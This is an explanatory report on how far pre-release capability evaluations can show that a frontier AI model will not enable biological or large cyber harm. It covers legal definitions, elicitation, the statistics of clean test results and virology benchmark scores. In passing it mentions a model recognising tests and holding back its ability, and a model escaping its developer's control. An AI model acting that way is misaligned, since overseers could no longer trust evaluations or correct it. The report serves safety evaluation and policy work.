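# Whether current evaluations can show that a frontier AI model will not enable mass-casualty or major cyber harm

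## The harms, the tests and the standard of proof

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. They write text and computer code, answer technical questions and increasingly carry out long tasks on their own. Some of these skills are also useful for making weapons or breaking into computer networks, so the companies that build the models and several government institutes test them before release. These tests, called capability evaluations, measure what a model can do, or help a person do, when testers try to get its best performance. Biological weapons and large cyberattacks get much of the attention because a model's help with either could plausibly lead to many deaths or very large losses.

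Suppose a company has just finished such a round of tests. Its new model did worse than specialists on a virology exam and failed to take over a simulated company network. Volunteers who used it for a laboratory task did no better than volunteers with a search engine. The model therefore stayed below the company's capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the company has promised stronger protections. The company could tell the public that it did not find meaningful help for an attacker in its tests, which describes the results of a few weeks of testing. It could also say that the model will not enable a mass-casualty attack, which is a forecast about everyone who will ever use the model. Much of the dispute over evaluations concerns how far the first statement supports the second.

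### The harms as legislators define them

Scientists have no agreed cut-off for a "mass-casualty" event or a "major" cyberattack, but American state legislators have had to define such harms in bills. State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 passed both chambers of the California Legislature in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The final text of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) lists "critical harms" that a model causes or "materially" enables. One is the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that results in mass casualties. Another is mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model either conducts the attack or gives precise instructions for it. The drafters put no number on "mass casualties".

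The law that California did adopt, SB 53 of September 2025, defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage to or loss of property, from a single incident (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, an unofficial archive copy). The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

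New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, set the threshold at death or serious injury for 100 or more people or at least $1 billion in damages, according to the text quoted by the blogger thezvi in *RTFB*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to California's law. She signed the resulting amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendment repeals and replaces the earlier article, according to the text on the New York State Senate's site. The companion Assembly bill, published on the same site, uses California's figures of more than fifty people or more than $1 billion.

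The differences between these definitions affect how a test result should be read. Under SB 53, a cyberattack counts only if no human meaningfully supervises the model. That clause excludes a billion-dollar intrusion in which a criminal group steers the model step by step, whereas SB 1047 would have covered precise instructions to human attackers if the target was critical infrastructure. Because of the single-incident rule, a model could also help to cause $2 billion of damage through a hundred separate $20 million attacks, none of which would meet California's definition. Testers and developers mostly use the words more loosely, for harm on about this scale whether or not a person directs the model, and that sense is more useful for judging tests.

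The statutes also exclude harm from information that is already public. SB 1047 exempted information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Nathan Calvin explained the limit of this exemption in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. If a model combined obscure virology papers as an expert would, and someone used the result to release a bioweapon, the harm would still count even though each paper was public. SB 53 exempts information that is available in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model", so a developer cannot defend itself by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer.

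### The chain from a model to a harm

Several steps lie between a model's answer and a catastrophe, and an attack fails if any one of them fails. The table lists these steps in simplified form, with the kind of test relevant to each. The cyber range in the first row is a simulated computer network in which testers measure an attacker's skill.

| Link | In biology | In a cyberattack | What measures it |
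|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model gives correct and relevant technical advice | The model finds and exploits a weakness | Written exams, computer-based tasks, cyber ranges |
| A person able to use it | A novice can follow the advice and notice errors | An operator can direct the model, or the model needs no operator | Trials of people with and without the model |
| Materials and access | Equipment, supplies and a place to work | A route into the target's systems | Almost nothing in model testing |
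| Execution | The practical work succeeds | The intrusion succeeds on live systems | Harmless fragments, in laboratory trials and cyber ranges |
| Failure of defences | Suppliers' checks, police and medicine fall short | Monitoring, security staff and backups fall short | Very little; some cyber ranges with defences switched on |

Most evaluations measure only the first one or two links, partly for practical reasons and partly for ethical ones. Nobody can run a full rehearsal of a biological attack, and a developer has no special knowledge of how many people want to commit one.

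The chance that one attempt succeeds is the product *c* × *u* × *m* × *e* × *d*, with one factor for each link, conditional on the links before it. The expected number of successful attacks is that product multiplied by *N*, the number of people who try. If a model raises *u* from 0.1 to 0.5 and nothing else changes, the expected number rises fivefold, though it may still be tiny because *m* or *d* is tiny. But the other terms will probably change too. A model that explains a technique can often also help a person find out why it went wrong, which raises *e*, and if an attack demands less skill, more people may try it, which raises *N*. Measuring only the first two factors is therefore not enough to determine the size of the risk, or to estimate with confidence how much the model changes it.

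A high score on a virology exam does not mean that an epidemic will follow, because later links in the chain may still prevent one. A low score, if it can be trusted, supports a much stronger conclusion, because a model that cannot give the dangerous help adds no risk further down the chain. Developers have good reason to like this inability argument, the claim that a model is safe to release because tests show it cannot give that help. It spares them from estimating the number of terrorists or the quality of hospital care. But the conclusion then depends entirely on having measured the first link correctly. Once a developer can no longer make the inability argument, it has to argue from the other links, most of which it neither controls nor measures.

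### Capability, uplift, marginal risk and total risk

People in this debate often confuse four quantities that can have very different values for the same model. Bicycle theft, with invented figures, can illustrate the differences.

A model has the *capability* if it can correctly explain how to open a common type of lock. Its *uplift* is how much it improves a person's chance of success over using other resources, such as the internet. If 20 of 100 would-be thieves open the lock with a search engine and 30 of 100 with the model, the uplift is ten percentage points and the risk ratio (the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it) is 1.5. *Marginal risk* is what the model adds beyond everything already available, including other models. If 28 of the 100 thieves can already open the lock with last year's chatbot, the new model adds only two. *Total risk* is the number of thefts the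 city should expect over the year from all causes, which depends on how many thieves there are, how good the locks are and what the police do.

Total risk can grow even when the increase from each model looks harmless. If ten models come out in succession and each raises the thieves' success rate by two percentage points, the rate goes from 20 to 40 percent. A developer that reports only marginal risk may be accurate about its own model and still leave out the total risk, which is what a public authority most needs to know. Conversely, a regulator who looks only at capability will treat a model as dangerous even if it tells people nothing they could not have read in a library.

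The earliest draft of SB 1047 included a form of uplift in its central definition. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a model had a "hazardous capability" if someone could use it to enable one of the listed harms in a way "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". Covered models were, roughly, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The baseline was therefore a world with no covered models, so a developer could not reduce its model's measured uplift by pointing to a competitor's large model. By June the drafters had changed the baseline to leave out only covered models without an exemption from the bill's main duties, so it now included models that their developers had certified as safe. With the thieves' figures above, a similar change of baseline reduces the uplift from ten points to two.

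### Open weights, closed models and safeguards

The value of a test result also depends on how people will access the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, or weights (the numbers set by training), run the model on their own machines and modify it. Users of a closed model send requests to the provider's service and never hold the parameters. The provider can therefore add safeguards around the model: refusals, filters on questions and answers, account monitoring, and vetted access for the most sensitive uses. The publisher of an open-weight model can train it to refuse requests, but users can remove the refusals with further training, and the publisher cannot recall copies already downloaded.

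Testers can run the same evaluation with safeguards off, to measure what the model can do, or with safeguards on, to measure what a user of the service can get from it. For an open-weight model, the relevant measurement is the one with safeguards off, preferably after strong elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, computing budget and further training that bring out a model's best performance. For a closed model, both matter. A low score with safeguards on might mean that the model is incapable or that a filter is blocking a capable model. In the second case, the result holds only while the filter works and nobody steals the parameters.

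SB 1047 also changed how it treated safeguards. Under its first version, a hazardous capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had modified the model. The final text required a testing procedure that took safeguards into account "as appropriate", though it also required developers to describe how they assess modifications after training, which it defined to include the removal of safeguards. A company with a capable model and good filters could have met the testing requirement, but would not have qualified for an exemption under the first version.

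### Reasonable assurance and reasonable care

The remaining question is how sure a developer has to be, and auditors have established terms for different levels of assurance. For *reasonable assurance*, an auditor gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion that the accounts are fairly stated. Professional standards describe this assurance as high but not absolute, since auditors work from samples, rely on judgement and can be deceived by fraud. For *limited assurance*, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk of error and concludes only that nothing has come to their attention to suggest that the accounts are wrong.

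A typical favourable evaluation is worded like a limited assurance report, in that the testers say they looked and nothing came to their attention. But even limited assurance requires an independent practitioner who works to stated criteria, and a developer's report on its own tests need not meet either condition.

SB 1047's drafters tried three standards in five months. Under the March 2024 version, a developer could escape the bill's main duties only by certifying, under penalty of perjury, that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or might come close to one. The version amended in June, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), instead required the developer to "provide reasonable assurance" that the model did not have such a capability and would not come close to one. It defined this assurance only as neither "full certainty"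 nor "practical certainty". Developers would also have had to specify in advance which tests and results would suffice for this assurance, in enough detail for third parties to repeat the tests.

Amendments in August replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout the bill. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) described this as a move to a well-established common law standard. Calvin said the change was made because models can behave in unexpected ways and developers cannot foresee every harm. He explained that reasonable care means the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation, and that relevant factors include the quality of the developer's safety protocol and of its investigation of risks. Some critics objected that even this standard required developers to be more confident than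 they could be.

Reasonable assurance concerns whether the evidence shows that a model lacks a dangerous capability or that its safeguards will contain it, while reasonable care concerns the developer's conduct. A company could take every sensible precaution, release a model that later helped someone kill thousands of people, and still have met its duty of care. That may well be a fair rule for liability, but compliance with it is weak evidence that the model is safe.

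The laws that followed set no level of proof for the model. In negotiations with the governor, New York's legislators dropped a ban on deploying models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their risk frameworks and summaries of their assessments. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. AGORA's copy of SB 53 sets no minimum test result for releasing a model. California therefore limits what the company in the opening example may claim mainly by forbidding it to mislead.

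The claim that a model "will not enable" mass-casualty or major cyber harm requires much more evidence than the claim that it "has not been shown to enable" such harm. The first claim covers every user, including the most skilled and patient, every tool that someone may later connect to the model, and every elicitation method, including those not yet invented. To support it, a company would need evidence about all of these, or a sound argument that they make no difference. The second claim is true even of a model that nobody has tested, so its value depends on how hard the testers looked and how likely they were to find a dangerous capability if the model had one.

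## What a failed attempt at harm can prove

When a model completes a dangerous task in a test, the testers know it can do at least that much, but when it fails, they know only that it failed with the prompts, tools and time they gave it. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that a failure therefore sets no upper bound on a model's capability, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether testers have drawn out its best performance. In their view, a misuse test can reassure only if the testers are better than the attackers at finding dangerous uses.

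Even the lower bound needs care, because a success depends on both the model and its tools. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, planted nine weaknesses in a program and ran a very small language model inside a larger pipeline of security software. The pipeline found all nine. Without the hand-built parts, the same model found none by the stricter of two measures and two by the looser one. The success therefore showed what the whole pipeline could do, which is still worth knowing because attackers can build pipelines too.

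### Elicitation

To bring out a model's best performance, testers can reword a request or add worked examples. They can also give the model a web browser, let it try many times, or place it inside scaffolding, which is software that lets a model plan, run code and check results over many steps. The most laborious method is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples of the task.

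Elicitation can change a model's score a great deal. Barnett and Thiergart cite a test in which GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, exploited 5 percent of the examples of one common type of software flaw. With new scaffolding from another team, the same model exploited 71 percent on a single attempt and 100 percent with several attempts. The original score, read as an upper bound, would have been too low by a factor of at least fourteen. Riegler and colleagues point to a set of 89 computer tasks on which one fixed model's pass rate ranged from 20 to 80 percent, depending on the scaffolding. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI studies, describes a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation as only a claim about a test configuration.

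Barnett and Thiergart concede, however, that evaluations for misuse need to consider only what humans can get out of the model, not its true limit. Testers also have some advantages over attackers, because a developer can give them a version without refusal training and let them fine-tune it, while the public gets only a monitored service. These advantages disappear if someone steals the model's parameters or the developer publishes them, and they may not be enough against a state with its own specialists and private data. In December 2024, Barnett and Thiergart thought it "extremely likely" that the evaluations of the time overlooked important threats or failed to bring out what the models could do. They supported this with examples but did not measure how often evaluations fail in these ways.

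To show what a failed attempt at harm proves, a developer would have to compare its own effort with that of plausible attackers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' published safety policies, gave one company 50 percent on this point. The company had promised to use prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tool use so as not to underestimate its models, but it had not shown that these methods would match what attackers might try.

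### What a developer has to assume

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) sets out the assumptions a developer makes when it treats a model's failure on a test as a sign of safety.

- *Complete threat models.* The testers have considered every route to harm that an attacker could find. If they examine three routes and attackers know a fourth, failures on the three prove little.
- *Valid proxy tasks.* Testers cannot ask a model to carry out a real attack, so they use a harmless stand-in. A model that fails the stand-in must also be unable to do the real thing. An unexpected way around the tested step breaks this link.
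- *Adequate elicitation.* The testers have got at least as much out of the model as the attackers in question would.

The authors believe that developers with enough expert help might be able to justify all three assumptions for misuse by people. They see no current way to justify them for harm that an AI system causes on its own initiative. They want regulators to make developers publish their assumptions and defend them before outside experts, and to halt development where the defence fails. A developer that relies on today's result for its next model must also assume that warning signs will appear before the dangerous ability does, and early enough for someone to notice.

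Each assumption can fail for ordinary reasons. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK's AI Safety Institute, sets out a structured argument that a model is too weak to add much cyber risk, and lists ways the argument could fail. Governments keep some attack methods secret, so a company's threat model may omit them. Commercial pressure gives testers a reason to choose tasks that the model does badly. Other developers and attackers have little incentive to disclose better elicitation methods. The paper suggests independent review and cautious thresholds as partial remedies.

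### Counting failures

Suppose that all three assumptions hold and only chance remains. A model that sometimes succeeds can still fail every run by bad luck. If testers make *n* independent attempts and all of them fail, the usual 95 percent upper bound on the true success rate *p* is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

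For 10 failed runs, the upper bound on the success rate is about 26 percent, and for 100 it is about 3 percent. Dividing three by the number of runs approximates the bound well once there are more than a few dozen runs. Ten failures are too few to rule out that a model succeeds a quarter of the time, though they don't imply that it actually does.

Attackers can also try more than once. The chance of at least one success in *m* independent tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*, where *p* is the chance of success per try. If *p* is 1 percent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The same model has a 37 percent chance of producing no successes in 100 test runs, so a company could report no successes for a model that would probably work for a persistent attacker. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that testers need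 299 runs to have less than a 5 percent chance of seeing no successes from a model with a 1 percent success rate. For a rate of one in 10,000, they need almost 30,000 runs.

These figures assume that trials are independent, and testers can easily overestimate how independent theirs are. As Kaur points out, an expert who sends a hundred prompts and adapts each one to the last answer has run one trial. A second trial means starting over with a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing over from the first. Prompts written from the same template also tend to succeed or fail together. If 100 prompts come in groups of ten, and outcomes within each group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 53 independent prompts.

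The attacker's 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries also assumes that each try has an independent 1 percent chance of success. But a 1 percent success rate might mean that the model always defeats one target in a hundred and never the other ninety-nine, in which case 100 tries against one of the ninety-nine would all fail. Software can repeat an intrusion attempt with little effort, though each failure may alert the defenders, while a practical attempt in biology uses up materials and takes weeks of work. The repeated-tries calculation therefore fits automated cyberattacks much better than biological ones.

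### Weighing a clean result

More runs reduce the effect of luck, but they do not help if the test cannot detect the dangerous ability. The important measure of that problem is the detection rate, the share of dangerous models that the test would flag.

If 20 of 100 models are dangerous, a test that detects 70 percent of dangerous models and never flags a harmless one will flag 14 and miss 6. The 80 harmless models also pass, so 6 of the 86 models that pass are dangerous, or 7 percent. If the test detects 95 percent, it misses one, and the share falls to 1 in 81, or 1.2 percent. The table repeats the calculation for other starting beliefs about how likely a model is to be dangerous.

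| Detection rate | Chance of danger after a clean result, starting from 5% | Starting from 20% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.6% | 14.9% | 41.2% |
| 70% | 1.6% | 7.0% | 23.1% |
| 95% | 0.3% | 1.2% | 4.8% |

In this example, a clean result always lowers the estimated chance of danger, but a weak test lowers it only slightly. The final estimate also depends heavily on the starting belief. A developer who thought its model was very probably harmless and a critic who thought it was as likely to be dangerous as harmless could accept the same test, agree on its detection rate, and still reach very different conclusions.

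Whether 1.2 percent is low enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur derives the rule that if releasing a dangerous model is *L* times as bad as delaying a safe one, the developer should release only when the odds of danger are no more than 1 to *L*. If a regulator sets *L* at 100, the test with the 95 percent detection rate narrowly fails, because it leaves odds of 1 to 80. A rate of 96 percent would be just enough. For a harm with thousands of deaths, a regulator might well choose a much larger *L*, which would require a higher detection rate.

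False alarms weaken the evidence too. Suppose a team of expert testers can elicit harmful output from 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. If the team fails to elicit any from a model that had a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, that chance falls to 2.7 percent. If the team would instead have succeeded against 85 percent of acceptable models, the chance falls only to about 14 percent. A high attack success rate therefore does not by itself show that a test is informative. These rates are Kaur's illustrations and do not describe any real team.

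A second test helps only if it can catch dangerous models that the first one misses. Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, and each test detects 70 percent of dangerous models. If the tests are independent and the model passes both, the chance falls to 2.2 percent. If both tests miss the same models, for instance because the testers used the same poor scaffolding in each, the chance stays at 7 percent, the same as after one test.

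### Why nobody knows the detection rate

The calculations above take the detection rate as given. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) proposes a model of what determines it. The paper places danger on a single scale from 0 to 10, and AI models above a threshold of 5 are unacceptable. The chance that tests miss such a model is *e*^(−*S*), where *S* is the tests' total sensitivity across the levels between the threshold and the model's true level.

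In one of their examples, sensitivity is constant and the chance of missing a model at the top of the scale, where models are most dangerous, is just under 0.1. If sensitivity instead drops to 0.1 above level 6, as might happen if evaluators lacked the money to build harder tests, that chance rises to 0.4. This happens even though the tests still work well up to the threshold and a little beyond it. A sensitivity of 0.5 between levels 5 and 6 reproduces the 0.4 figure, since *S* is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.9 and *e*^(−0.9) is about 0.41.

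Bova and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration. They found it hard to infer actual sensitivity from published evaluations by Apollo Research and METR, two organisations that test frontier models. Such reports typically give the percentage of tasks on which a model succeeded or misbehaved, not the share of dangerous models that the tests would flag. Real tests can also raise false alarms, which their analysis excludes, and the rate of misses may change as models improve. They concluded that evaluators would need separate experiments to calibrate each measure. They modelled only a lower bound on danger and left an upper-bound version as an open question.

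The standard way to calibrate a medical test is to try it on people known to have the disease. The equivalent here is a positive control, a reference model known to have the dangerous ability. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests flag them. Publishing those rates would be easy and useful, but not conclusive. If a test flags five reference models out of five, the 95 percent lower bound on its detection rate is only about 55 percent. To raise that bound to 95 percent, the test would have to flag 59 out of 59. The reference models would also have to resemble the new model, which they would not if, for example, the new model recognised tests and held back its ability.

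### When failure is good evidence

Developers can still support inability arguments with rule-out tests, which test a skill that seems necessary for the harm, so that failure counts as evidence of safety. *Safety Cases* (2024) adds conditions to the standard argument. The model must fail even after fine-tuning for the task, it must remain incapable for as long as it is in use, and the testers must be about as good as users at thinking of harmful strategies.

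Goemans and colleagues recommend starting with the easiest ways to cause unacceptable harm. In their example, the developer tests whether the model can help a technical non-expert find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. The tests can be as basic as identifying which file contains a flaw. If the model cannot help with these tasks, it probably cannot help with harder attacks. But "easiest" means easiest for people, and Barnett and Thiergart warn that AI systems may have very different strengths. A model could in principle fail a step that people find simple and still cause the same harm another way.

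A model's failure at many easy and necessary steps is strong evidence that it cannot carry out the harm. Suppose that a harm requires five skills, that the model fails the test for each, and that each test has a 30 percent chance of missing a skill the model has. A model with all five skills would fail every test only about 0.2 percent of the time if the errors are independent. If the errors share a cause, such as bad scaffolding, the probability could be as high as 30 percent, so the tests should differ in design.

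How far a model falls short also matters. GPT-4 Turbo scored only 5 percent, but that score showed it already had some of the relevant ability, which better scaffolding could then bring out. Better scaffolding can do much less for a model that cannot follow the question, write working code or correct an obvious error. Early language models often had these limits, and developers had good reason to think them too weak to help much in a serious attack. Goemans and colleagues propose keeping such a margin deliberately, by setting thresholds low enough that better elicitation after release would not make the model dangerous.

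The margin disappears as models improve. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that safety arguments would rely on inability at first, and much less once systems crossed dangerous thresholds. In early 2025 Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, said in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". Models were by then approaching expert scores on some biology benchmarks. In the same article, Lawrence Chan of METR said that developers would instead have to argue that a capable model cannot do harm under close supervision, and that the field was "not at all" ready to test such claims.

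The prediction was roughly right for cyberattacks. Riegler and colleagues report that by spring 2026, in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a restricted preview of an Anthropic model had completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts. No developer can use that simulation to argue that this model is unable to carry out such an attack. The result also shows how a small sample can mislead. If the true success rate was 30 percent, a team that stopped after three attempts would have had a 34 percent chance of seeing no success.

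### Is the limit absolute?

The claim that failures set no upper bound is literally correct, because no finite series of failures can rule out a method that nobody has thought of yet. But reasonable assurance does not require certainty against every future elicitation technique. One participant in an online debate about evaluations, *Why are you sure that effective “evals” can exist even in principle?*, argued that such certainty is hopeless as a research goal because it would require something close to a complete science of AI.

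Barnett and Thiergart also make the stronger claim that a failed attempt to find a capability is not, on its own, strong evidence that the capability is absent. The strength of the evidence depends on the test's detection rate. A clean result from a test with a known detection rate of 95 percent cuts a 20 percent chance of danger to about 1 percent, which is strong evidence by most standards, but a clean result from a test with an unknown rate might mean almost nothing. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how good the tests are, which researchers could investigate, and less about logic. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly describes current tests as "not yet sufficient" to rule out a given harmful capability.

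Kaur calls the view that safety benchmarks are worthless an overcorrection. Suppose testers want to know whether a model gives harmful output once in a hundred prompts or half as often. If 520 prompts produce no harmful output, the odds of the higher rate fall by a factor of about 14. Even if one answer is harmful, they fall by a factor of almost 7, because the higher rate would produce about five on average. But when testers compare a rate below about 1.4 in 100,000 with half that rate, even 100,000 clean prompts would not halve the odds of the higher one. It is unknown whether the rarest catastrophic requests fall in that range. For those harms, a larger set of fixed prompts would probably help little, and a few skilled, independent attempts with a measured detection rate would be more useful.

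Better data will not resolve every disagreement. *The limits of black box evaluations two hypotheticals* argues that people with different theories of how AI models work will interpret the same test results differently, because their interpretations depend on assumptions they usually leave unstated. In the terms used above, they assign different detection rates to the same test. However, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that gaps in evaluation create uncertainty but do not prove that a dangerous hidden capability exists.

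The limit also varies with how long a result has to hold. The developer of a closed model can repeat its tests when a new elicitation technique appears, and restrict or withdraw the model if the results change. Each result therefore has to hold only until the next test, provided that nobody steals the parameters. The publisher of an open-weight model cannot restrict or withdraw it after release. Goemans and colleagues ask for more foresight in the safety argument for such a model, since people may still be running copies years later with tools that did not exist at the time of testing.

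## Written and computer-based biology tests

Developers usually use written exams to check the first link in the chain, whether a model gives correct biological advice. Ho and Berg found in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025) that automatically graded exams, or benchmarks, made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's biological evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. Exams are easy to repeat, need no laboratory and produce scores that outsiders can compare between models. In early 2023, models still scored below specialists on most of these benchmarks, which supported a simple argument that they were not capable enough to enable serious harm.

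### How the Virology Capabilities Test works

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 322 questions about laboratory work that has gone wrong. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risk, built the test around methods with both peaceful and harmful uses and left out overtly hazardous material. The test therefore measures the ability to do weapons work only indirectly.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the format. Virologists wrote the questions and reviewed each other's work. Each question sets out a scenario, sometimes with an image, followed by four to ten statements. A model gets credit only if it marks every true statement and no false one. Marking statements at random would earn credit on average once in 16 tries with four statements, and once in 1,024 with ten.

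SecureBio gave 36 expert virologists questions from their own sub-fields and let them use the internet. They averaged 22.1 percent. An expert at the 78th percentile scored 30.8 percent, and OpenAI uses 31 percent as its threshold for strong expert performance.

The all-or-nothing scoring makes differences in accuracy look larger than they are. If errors are independent, a person who judges each statement correctly 78 percent of the time gets a six-statement question right about 23 percent of the time. At 92 percent per statement, the figure is 61 percent. A model with nearly three times the experts' score may be only moderately better at judging a single statement.

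Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that the latest models score 55 to 61 percent, on a par with teams of top virologists. SecureBio's own figures for the full test reached that range later in 2026. In April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 52.0 percent, already above every expert who had taken the test. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives about 54 percent for the next model, and GPT-6 Astra scored 57.8 percent in September. The model that OpenAI released in November scored about 61 percent, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). That model did equally well on a revised version of the test with fewer shortcuts to the right answer, so clues in the wording probably do not explain the high scores.

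The claim that a model beats every expert warrants some caution because SecureBio's experts often answer only some of the questions. On another SecureBio test, one expert answered only two questions.

### What refusals do to a score

Models often refuse questions about dangerous biology, and a refusal earns no marks. OpenAI therefore also reports an upper bound that counts every refusal as a correct answer. The table gives both figures for GPT-6 Astra on the four tests that OpenAI uses to judge whether a model could help novices create known threats.

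| Test | Format | Expert threshold | Score | Refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (VCT) | 322 questions, mark all true statements | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 short written answers | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 multiple-choice questions | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 short written answers | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

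SecureBio instead drops refused questions from the calculation. That method would give OpenAI's VCT run a score of about 60 percent, so the same answers can score 56, 60 or 63 percent.

Whether the model passes the threshold on the tacit knowledge test depends on the method used. OpenAI later released GPT-Rosalind-6, a version for approved laboratories that has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra but refuses less. It scored 78.3 percent (47 of 60 questions), compared with Astra's 63.3 percent (38 of 60), according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). The upper bound fell from 90 to 85 percent, so Astra's upper bound had been somewhat too high, but it was much closer than the raw score to what the model knew.

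Test conditions can also distort comparisons. Infobae reports that OpenAI corrected Astra's score on World Class Bio, SecureBio's test of very rare specialist knowledge, from 61.6 to 59.2 percent. Astra had web search in the run that produced the first figure, but the models it was compared with did not.

### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score too high for it to distinguish between them. Most biology benchmarks became saturated quickly. LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, tests general research skills such as reading figures, working with DNA sequences and finding errors in laboratory procedures. The biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge. Ho and Berg compared WMDP-Bio to a science quiz, and by mid-2025 they considered both benchmarks largely saturated.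 They drew much of their data from Lennart Justen's 2025 comparison of models with experts, in which leading models outperformed the experts on tests of biological knowledge, protocol development and troubleshooting. The research organisation RAND also found leading models near or above expert level in a broad benchmarking study published in November 2025.

High scores on the easier exams show very little about how much practical help a model could give. *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (2026) examined a non-generative model, one that picks among given answers without composing text, and found that it scored 85.2 percent on WMDP-Bio. GPT-6 Astra scored 84.8 percent on 400 WMDP questions in an OpenAI experiment. The two question sets may differ, so the comparison is rough, but a test that gives such different systems similar scores cannot measure practical help.

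RAND researchers later looked at which questions still carry information. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, used item response theory, a statistical method for estimating the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together. In a common version, the chance of a correct answer is

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

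where *θ* is the test-taker's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong from weak test-takers. Take two models with abilities of 3 and 4, and set *a* to 1. On a question of difficulty 0, they succeed 95 and 98 percent of the time, which is hardly a difference. At difficulty 3.5, they succeed 38 and 62 percent of the time. The RAND team found that many benchmark tasks were no longer informative, and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks thought to matter for real-world risk. An average over all questions can therefore hide the progress that matters most.

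Harder formats restore some of the lost information. *LABBench2* (2026), the successor to LAB-Bench, requires written answers and has tasks in which models must work from files or search for sources. Accuracy fell by 26 to 46 percent, depending on the model. But written answers are harder to grade. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested an automated grader on laboratory instructions and concluded that its accuracy needed more rigorous study.

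### Where models still score below the threshold

ProtocolQA, originally part of LAB-Bench, presents published procedures with serious errors added, describes the failed result and asks how to fix it. OpenAI changed 108 of the questions to require written answers and tested 19 scientists with doctorates, whose 80th-percentile score was 54 percent. GPT-5.3 Codex, an OpenAI model from early 2026, scored 43.8 percent, and GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4 percent. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, reports that scores on OpenAI's tests of this kind fell slightly with GPT-6.2, so models probably still trail the experts here.

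This gap is less reassuring than it seems. With 108 questions, Astra's score has a margin of error of about nine points either way, and the true gap to the threshold is also about nine points if Astra could have correctly answered the questions it refused. The threshold depends on roughly the fourth-best score among 19 people. More importantly, an attacker may not need the skill being tested, which is finding errors that someone planted in a published procedure. Ho and Berg point out that an attacker could look up the correct version.

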